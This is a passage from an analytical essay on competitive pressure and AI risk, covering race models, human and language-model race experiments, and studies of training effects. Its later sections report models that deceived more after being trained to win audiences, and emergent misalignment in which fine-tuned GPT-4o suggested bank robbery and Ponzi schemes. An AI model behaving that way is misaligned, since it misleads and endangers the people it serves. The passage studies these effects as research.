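*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes one economic route to this result. As AI becomes more capable, firms use it more widely, and people lose the jobs that support them. Eventually they can no longer afford basic necessities in an economy that AI dominates. Much of the work to prevent this would have to happen outside AI companies, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

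The result of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is clearer here than it was for Uber. A firm that refuses to automate loses business to one that automates, and the transition continues, just as it would have without Bob in Grace's story.

A defender of the split can classify this scenario in two ways. They can say it is not a loss of control over AI, because each owner can still correct or switch off its own system. The two categories then remain separate, but a risk register based on them has no place for what may be an existential catastrophe. Or they can call it passive loss of control, because people as a whole can no longer change course without enormous sacrifice. The scenario then has a place in the register, but control depends on competition between owners, so the two categories are no longer causally independent.

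*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in this account and in a related one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs a defence, because people without wages buy less, which hurts the firms that replaced them, and they can vote for restrictions while their votes still count. A supporter could reply that Kulveit and colleagues are describing several systems that weaken together. A government may stop listening to voters who no longer supply the labour or taxes it needs. Reasoning alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on whether political resistance grows faster than people's influence declines.

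There is little direct evidence for this scenario so far. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, describes the structural risks of such agents as mostly theoretical. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, because its early stages would look much like ordinary business adoption.

### Can it explain anything after the fact?

If a theory predicts nothing unusual in the early stages of the process it describes, critics can complain that no evidence could refute it. The same complaint applies to the structural perspective in general, because every company has competitors, budgets and deadlines. After any disaster, an analyst can find an incentive that seems to explain it.

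The Uber crash shows that this danger is real. The story that engineers disabled a brake to keep up with competitors was plausible and fitted the theory well, but the companies gave investigators a different reason for disabling it. People can check such stories, though. The NTSB examined the car's records and the company's decisions, and its findings support some parts of the structural explanation better than others.

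Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test also turns a vague statement about incentives into a claim that could be false. Someone who says that competition caused a harm must also say that the risk would have remained about as high with a different person in charge. Their article lists questions that analysts can ask before anything goes wrong, such as whether a technology makes defensive actions hard to distinguish from offensive ones, or creates new trade-offs between safety and performance. They admit that the effects of technological change are very hard to predict. A stricter approach is to state in advance, as formal racing models do, how much safety competitors will give up and under what conditions.

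### Does it leave nobody to blame?

In the dispute over the word "accident", Rohin Shah worried that calling a harm "structural" lets everyone involved say that competition left them no choice. The commenter on *Clarifications* who would not call the Uber crash simply an accident similarly wrote that the engineers may have told themselves they had no choice because their livelihoods were at risk. He allowed that this might have been true.

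Incentives can explain a decision without excusing it. In the Uber case, the person at the last step, backup driver Vasquez, faced the criminal consequences. Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

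The NTSB ranks causes, though it does not assign blame. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds this ranking inexplicable, because the NTSB had itself shown that an operator's attention inevitably lapses after many uneventful trips.

The recommendations fit the structural perspective better. The NTSB addressed all six to organisations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to Uber and one to the association of state vehicle administrators. Each organisation got a specific task, such as requiring developers to apply before they test, so each had a definite share of the responsibility.

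This works less well for gradual disempowerment, where millions of buyers and many governments make the relevant decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that no legitimate authority can impose a solution on countries. They recommend starting early on shared norms and institutions, citing the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that even rivals can sometimes agree. Without such an agreement, the objection has some force, because an investigator would have nobody to send the recommendations to.

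## Calculating how competition between owners lowers safety

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that competition can make an owner's own AI systems less safe, but they do not say by how much. Researchers can calculate this with formal models of technology races. Such a model needs a number for how much each competitor minds losing, so one can vary that number and see whether the risk of disaster changes. The risk should stay the same if the split's two questions are causally independent.

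*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that much of the later work refers back to. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

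A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains no more than a tenth of the range of capabilities. If µ is 0.1, a completely reckless team beats any completely careful one.

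### When no team knows its capability

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard it is to build such an AI. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

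- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth *s* to it, while a rival's win at the same level of safety is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The difference is *es*, so the team gains ε × *es*/µ.
- In the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

Every team will keep cutting its safety while the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when the two are equal, at *s* = µ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If µ is at least *en*, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team chooses complete safety.

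With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose *s* = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, *s* falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%. The highest enmity at which two teams take no risk is 0.5. At 0.6, the risk is 17%.

### Why information raises the risk

A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. They seldom win, and their precautions matter only if they win, so they lose little by dropping them. Stronger teams can be more cautious, but not much more, because the weak teams' risk-taking has narrowed the gap.

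With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the formula becomes *s* = *c*/1.5. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 2/3. Average safety is therefore 0.44, and the risk of disaster is about 56%. In general, the risk is 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when µ is below *en* − *e* + 1. For larger µ, the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up's expected payoff is almost *s* − Δ if it overtakes the leader and (1 − *e*)*s* if it gives up. It gives up once *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger. With an enmity *e* of 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe, while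 one that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is below *e*. When µ is larger than *e*, the risk is that expression plus (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

| Risk of disaster at µ = 1 | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
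| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing, because each team then has to pick one level of safety for all situations. A team that knows more can take risks in exactly the situations where doing so benefits it.

Whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's makes a bigger difference to the risk of disaster when capability matters more. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 5, the risk is zero if teams have no information, 5% if they know their own capability and 19% if they know everyone's. A disaster usually requires both teams to be weak, which is rare, if they know only their own capability, but if they know everyone's, it is enough for the two to be close in capability.

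Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because extra teams then make a weak winner less likely. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

### Concern about who wins as a cause of disaster

Enmity measures how much it matters to each team who controls AI. In the table, when enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk for two teams without information rises from zero to 50%, with no change in the technology or the teams' abilities. In this model, then, concern over the first question produces the danger in the second, so the two are not causally independent.

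The concern may be reasonable. A government that expects a rival to use advanced AI for conquest has a high *e*, and so does a company that merely expects to lose its market. The formula is the same for both, so a well-founded fear of misuse by somebody else can raise the risk of losing control as much as greed can.

Exclusivity is unaffected, as in the first section's invented example, because no team wants the disaster.

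Independence also survives under some conditions. With two uninformed teams and µ = 3, safety is complete at every level of enmity from 0 to 1. A defender of the split could say that AI is like this, because precautions slow development too little to be worth dropping. But if those two teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk is 16% at an enmity of 0.5 and 30% at 1.

### Racing with almost no enmity

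Armstrong and colleagues write that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," and in their formulas less enmity always means less risk. But when teams know only their own capability, some risk remains even as enmity approaches zero, because *en* − *e* + 1 approaches 1 and each team's safety therefore approaches its capability. For µ up to 1, the risk approaches 1 − *n*µ/(*n* + 1), which for two teams is 33% at µ = 1 and 67% at µ = 0.5.

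If all teams start out completely safe and enmity is tiny but not zero, only very weak teams, with a capability below *e*(*n* − 1), would gain by cutting their safety. Once they do, a slightly stronger team faces a less careful rival that could beat it. Even with so little enmity, it would rather win with slightly reduced safety than let that rival win. It therefore cuts its safety too, which gives the next team the same reason, and so on up to the strongest. In the end, a team with a capability of 0.6 has a safety of just under 0.6. If it were more careful, it might lose to a team with a capability and safety of 0.5.

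At exactly zero enmity, universal caution would also be stable, because no team would gain by abandoning it. The problem also disappears if teams can see each other's capabilities. At an enmity of 0.1, with two teams and µ = 1, the risk is 39% when each team knows only its own capability and 10% when each knows both teams' capabilities.

The teams in this case care who wins because some owners are less careful than others. Differences in controllability thus lead the teams to compete over ownership, and that competition in turn affects controllability.

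### Does a worse catastrophe stop the race?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Many people think losing control of AI would be far worse than that. Two recent models reach opposite conclusions about whether a sufficiently terrible outcome would make competitors stop.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who can deploy an AI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. The AI works with probability π and otherwise causes a disaster in which each player loses *D*. If only the first player to deploy gets *V*, that player expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*. The disaster term is the same for both, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

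For example, suppose the AI is worth 60, costs 10 to deploy and works half the time. If a disaster costs 100, the first player expects −30 and the second −50. If it costs 1,000, they expect −480 and −500. Going first is better by 20 in both cases, but the owner expects a profit only if the AI is worth more than 120 in the first case and more than 1,020 in the second. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows with the cost of the disaster.

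The effect is even stronger if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. This gives it an additional reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium and calculates as *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of success. The players who most fear losing control would therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. If *D* is 100 and the chances are 60% for the player's system and 50% for its rival's, the premium is 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would want to go first even with an AI worth almost nothing.

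Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium can instead be in a state's own interest if losing control would be harmful enough. In their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The winner of a race has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, while a pause removes the danger. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to its rival, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. *W*, the winner's advantage, plays much the same role as enmity.

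When two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) under the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty, a state that races beats one that pauses 82% of the time. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good, a state expects the following payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

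When *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Which one they end up in depends on trust. Below that range, each state races whatever the other does, and above it, each pauses.

These thresholds also depend on how much it matters who wins. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that minds its rival's victory less will stop for a smaller danger, so the two questions are not independent here either.

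The models give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about restraint. In Tan's model, a player who holds back faces the same chance of disaster as before, because the rival deploys anyway. His comparison leaves out the case where neither side deploys. In the example with an expected payoff of −30, two players who could trust each other to wait would both do better by waiting. Tan replies that he is describing a race already under way, when a rival's acceleration is the default. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause eliminates the danger, and even a lone pause reduces it from 15% to about 12%, because the careful state may still win.

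Their version of a moratorium is unusually attractive, however, because one of the states still ends up with a safe superintelligence when both pause. If both instead stopped indefinitely and regarded this as no better than losing safely, *C* would have to exceed about 5.7, not 1.6, before a state preferred a mutual halt to racing alone. The cost that governments perceive also matters. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes as signs that this perceived cost is rising, but none of these shows that a government would accept second place.

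### When competitors can respond to each other

Competitors in these models choose once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both possible, and at high levels, racing is not an equilibrium.

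Suppose two evenly matched firms would each raise their profits by 10% a year by racing at full speed, or by 5% a year by going only as fast as safety work allows. If racing carried a constant 3% chance of disaster each year, both firms would be better off racing, because they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else. If the chance were 8% a year, both would be better off holding back.

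Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 model leads to a different conclusion about information because nobody in it can react, so knowledge only helps teams decide when to gamble. Transparency therefore seems more useful when competitors can respond to each other than in a final sprint. Tan similarly expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from the finish, but he thinks a player that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

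### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

A company may go too fast even if it does not care who wins, because others bear much of the harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates this effect from the contest for commercial leadership. He models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

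Removing the contest first eliminates over 90% of the gap between those two probabilities. If the shared harm is removed first, the contest accounts for less of the gap, because the two causes multiply each other's effects, as haste and rivalry did in the invented example. Gan averages over both orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. That share falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

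These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose to race at that speed. His result is therefore an estimate of how strong the contest would have to be to produce that speed, and it cannot show that real companies race for this reason. No strength of contest fits his assumptions if the period is shorter than about 13 months.

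The calculation still suggests that indifference to who wins would not be enough to make a company safe. Gan's companies would also have to bear the harm they cause one another. In his model, both problems disappear if every company immediately publishes everything it learns, because nobody can get ahead and each company's research adds to the danger of its own systems. He acknowledges that real releases come late, leave things out, and also reach foreign rivals.

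### Three dangers of a race between states

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a related case without a formal model. It argues that a race between the United States and China would expose each country to three dangers: its rival might overtake it, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. Being overtaken belongs under the "who" question and losing control under the "whether" question. War, like Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of nuclear deterrence, fits neither.

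They argue that trying to avoid being overtaken makes the other two dangers worse. A race would speed up the automation of military decisions and make the balance of power harder to judge. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Racing would also leave less time and fewer resources for alignment research, and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. The secrecy of a race would hinder public debate about the risks.

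Leopold Aschenbrenner took the opposing view in 2024, arguing that the United States should race in order to be safe, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for precautions. The 2013 model supports him up to a point, because a leader whose rivals can see its capability chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, which rises with its lead. But in that model the lead comes from luck. If a country has to race to gain a lead and its rival speeds up in response, the gap may not grow.

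Rendall and colleagues add political objections: China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and the US government might not spend its lead on safety. They also doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. If they are right, enmity comes partly from what each side says about the other, so it may be easier to change than the technology.

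### Does safety really cost speed?

All these arguments assume that an owner can gain speed by giving up safety. Rendall and colleagues say that building advanced AI is faster and easier without regard for its safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the assumption an explicit condition, arguing that if alignment slows the growth of capability, competing economies will reduce alignment to the lowest level they can tolerate.

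The 2013 model scores each team as *c* − *s*, which assumes that each unit of safety takes away one unit of capability. If the score is instead *c* − *ks*, where *k* is the capability lost per unit of safety, the equilibrium without information becomes *s* = µ/(*ken*). At µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero for two teams, and from 80% to 60% for five. If safety doesn't slow a team down, or even helps it win, no team has a reason to cut it, and enmity doesn't affect the risk.

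Some safety may help a company win. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that competition need not reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In a 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield likewise include market demand, liability law and regulation among the incentives for responsible development, but they warn that competition can still lead companies to invest too little in safety.

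The model can also include liability. Suppose a team that causes a disaster must pay a penalty *L*, on the scale where a successful AI is worth 1. The same reasoning as before gives *s* = (*L* + µ(1 + *L*)/*n*)/(*e* + *L*), up to a maximum of 1.

| Risk at µ = 1, enmity 1, no information | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50% | 80% |
| Penalty of half the prize | 17% | 47% |
| Penalty equal to the prize | 0% | 30% |

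So a penalty works even if the teams hate each other as much as before. But it only works if owners expect to pay it, and after the worst disasters there might be no court left to collect. Tan therefore proposes that companies deposit money before they deploy a system and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. In his model, the penalty would have to be twice what each player would lose in the catastrophe to remove the suicide region. He admits that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

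Customers are a weaker safeguard against faults they cannot see. They will notice if an assistant books calls in the wrong time zone, and may switch to a better one, but they are unlikely to notice a misaligned system that behaves well until its circumstances change, like the agent that seemed to have learned to collect a coin. A company that spends six months looking for such a fault releases its product later whether or not it finds one, and its customers notice only the delay.

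How much firms must give up to be safe also depends on whether spending more on safety research can replace taking more time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it cannot, because safety research advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. In Gan's model spending helps somewhat, but if a rule made each company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research while they continued to race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Gan leaves customers out of the companies' payoffs, so he may underestimate how cautious the companies would be. But customers' demand for reliable products would not remove the pressure to hurry if the necessary knowledge takes years to acquire.

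## Checking the calculation in experiments with people and language models

The racing models assume that competitors give up safety whenever doing so benefits them, but real people might not. Even if they do, control weakens only if hurried work produces systems that behave in ways their owners did not want and the owners then struggle to correct or stop them. Researchers have tested parts of this argument separately, some by having people play a simulated race and others by training language models and observing what changed.

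### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the prize.

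Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each for the round, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If the two players chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the one who chose Safe earned 0.6.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

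Suppose Ann and Ben race for nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 60%. If both always choose Safe, they tie, and each earns 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize.

If Ben chooses Unsafe in the first round and Safe afterwards, while Ann stays Safe throughout, Ben wins by half a step. He earns 2.4 + 8 + 100 = 110.4 points and has a 60% × 1/9 = 6.7% chance of losing them, so his expected score is about 103. Ann earns 0.6 + 8 = 8.6.

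Ann could have caught up with a single Unsafe choice in the second round. She and Ben would then have tied at 60 points, each with a 6.7% risk and an expected score of about 56 points. Someone who would never have started taking risks therefore has a strong reason to take one after falling behind. This is still true when the maximum risk is 90%, where Ann could expect 54 points.

The same arithmetic gives the expected earnings of players who never change their choice.

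| Expected points over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player facing this kind of rival does best by matching the rival's choice, like the states in Roussel and colleagues' model.

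### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both treatments, and the two averages differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. This may be because, as the table shows, the best choice in both treatments depends on what the rival will do. In the 10% treatment, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in each of the other two. Both of these differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

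To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had participants choose one of six gambles before the race. The safest gave 28 points for certain, and the riskiest gave either 2 or 70 with equal probability. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race, at any level of maximum risk. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, earlier experiments with repeated cooperation games have also usually found that people's choices in such gambles poorly predict how they play.

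After these null results, the researchers looked for other patterns. The strongest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a model that also accounted for the gap between the players. People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round, the effect is smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the relationship disappears or reverses slightly.

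The result may be mixed because Unsafe choices put people ahead. The leaders in these races therefore include many people who choose Unsafe out of habit, which can hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that falling behind sustains Unsafe choices, but acknowledge that their analysis was exploratory and cannot establish causes.

The estimated response to the opponent also depends on the statistical method. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimate is less than half as large and falls just short of significance (p = 0.057). The larger estimate may partly reflect pairs in which both people already liked Unsafe. But two people who had copied each other until both always played Unsafe would look the same in the data, so the smaller estimate may be too low.

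### Who suffers the setback

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team loses its payoff if there is a disaster. In this experiment, the setback falls only on the winner, or possibly on both players if they tie, and each player's risk depends only on their own choices. A participant who chose Unsafe was risking their own money, so the experiment does not show that people would endanger everyone to win.

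Players might be more careful if strangers stood to suffer, or less careful because other people would bear most of the harm, as in Gan's model. Under the rule, a player who finished behind kept the points from every round and faced no setback, whereas finishing second would not protect anyone from a global catastrophe.

The experiment tests one link in the chain, whether a rival's conduct leads an owner to choose less safe development. It does not show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and Unsafe paid more in every round anyway. A group playing alone for the same rewards would have helped to separate the effect of competition from the effect of the higher reward. The researchers also did not vary how much people minded losing, which is what enmity measures. Because "unsafe development" was only a label on a button, the experiment cannot show whether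 hasty work makes an AI system harder to control.

### Language models in the same race

Companies may eventually leave some decisions about speed and safety to AI systems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the same game, each against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's two models were fairly cautious, at 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

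Each model's play also varied less than people's. A clustering program sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fitted one of two, both starting with two Safe choices. Averages can mislead here, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano had an overall rate of 54%, almost the same as people's, but about half of its games matched none of the eleven patterns.

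Some models responded to the risk of a setback much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones at 10% and far less at 90%, so these are the better choices for a player who expects its opponent to choose the same way. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest risk and 54% at the highest. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level.

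A short description in the prompt could greatly change a model's choices. The researchers told models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the average rate stayed between 49% and 62% whichever gamble they had picked. These results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers measured people's attitudes but gave the models theirs as instructions. Still, if an owner handed such decisions to a model, its caution would depend heavily on what the owner told it.

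The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. In the 2013 model, adding teams usually raises the risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither result supports a simple rule, but the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the prediction.

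It is also unclear how well models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not one of the seven. It stated the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. When they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its choices could depend on which letter stood for which word. A model that picks "Safe" may therefore be responding partly to the word, and a cautious score in this game is weak evidence that the model would be cautious in a real company.

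The study tests whether AI systems would make the same choices as people if put in charge of a race. It does not test whether any company would put AI systems in charge, and, like the human experiment, it ends before anybody builds anything.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined a later link, from competition for an audience to the behaviour of the trained system. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign speeches for real political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

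For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked new messages from the trained and untrained models for several kinds of harm.

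The table gives the results for the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference to a message's appeal.

| Model and task | Win rate against untrained model | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
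| | | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Nine of the ten harms became more common. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often while inventing fewer figures.

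Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% refers to a win rate of 56.3%, not a rise in sales, and the two figures come from versions of Llama that were trained differently. In the version with the 14.0% rise, misleading pitches went from about 23 per thousand to 26. An example of this kind of error is describing a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

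The researchers count any figure that does not appear in the source as disinformation. In one case, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78. Populist language is an even weaker sign of misalignment, since a candidate might want more of it.

The extra errors in the study went against the models' instructions, which were to stay faithful to the source. Human raters preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which matches the simulated result. This confirms the gain in appeal but not the increase in deception, because the raters judged only which product they would rather buy.

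The results were less consistent with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%. Unsupported figures in campaign speeches did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%.

El and Zou left out the most important check, a comparison model trained on messages picked at random, so some of the extra errors could come from further training itself. It is also debatable how much of this is competition, since the training rewards whatever an audience likes, and a monopolist that wanted more clicks could train its model the same way. Competition matters to the argument because pressure from rivals may keep a firm from stopping such training.

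The result is misalignment if the seller sincerely told the model to be truthful, because the model now disobeys that instruction slightly more often. If the seller cares only about sales, the model is doing what he wants, and the harm falls on his customers. The experiment did not test whether the seller could correct the model afterwards, so it shows a change in behaviour under commercial pressure but not a loss of control.

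### Training for one harm and getting others

An owner might also deliberately train a model to do harm. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that the harm can spread beyond what the model was trained to do, which the owner probably wouldn't expect. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. This is called emergent misalignment.

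Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it also occurs well outside programming. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and then asked it 44 unrelated questions. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to someone who needed money quickly. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment. The matching sets of correct advice did not, so extra training alone can't explain the effect.

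Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model, o3-mini, when it was rewarded for inaccurate answers without being shown any examples.

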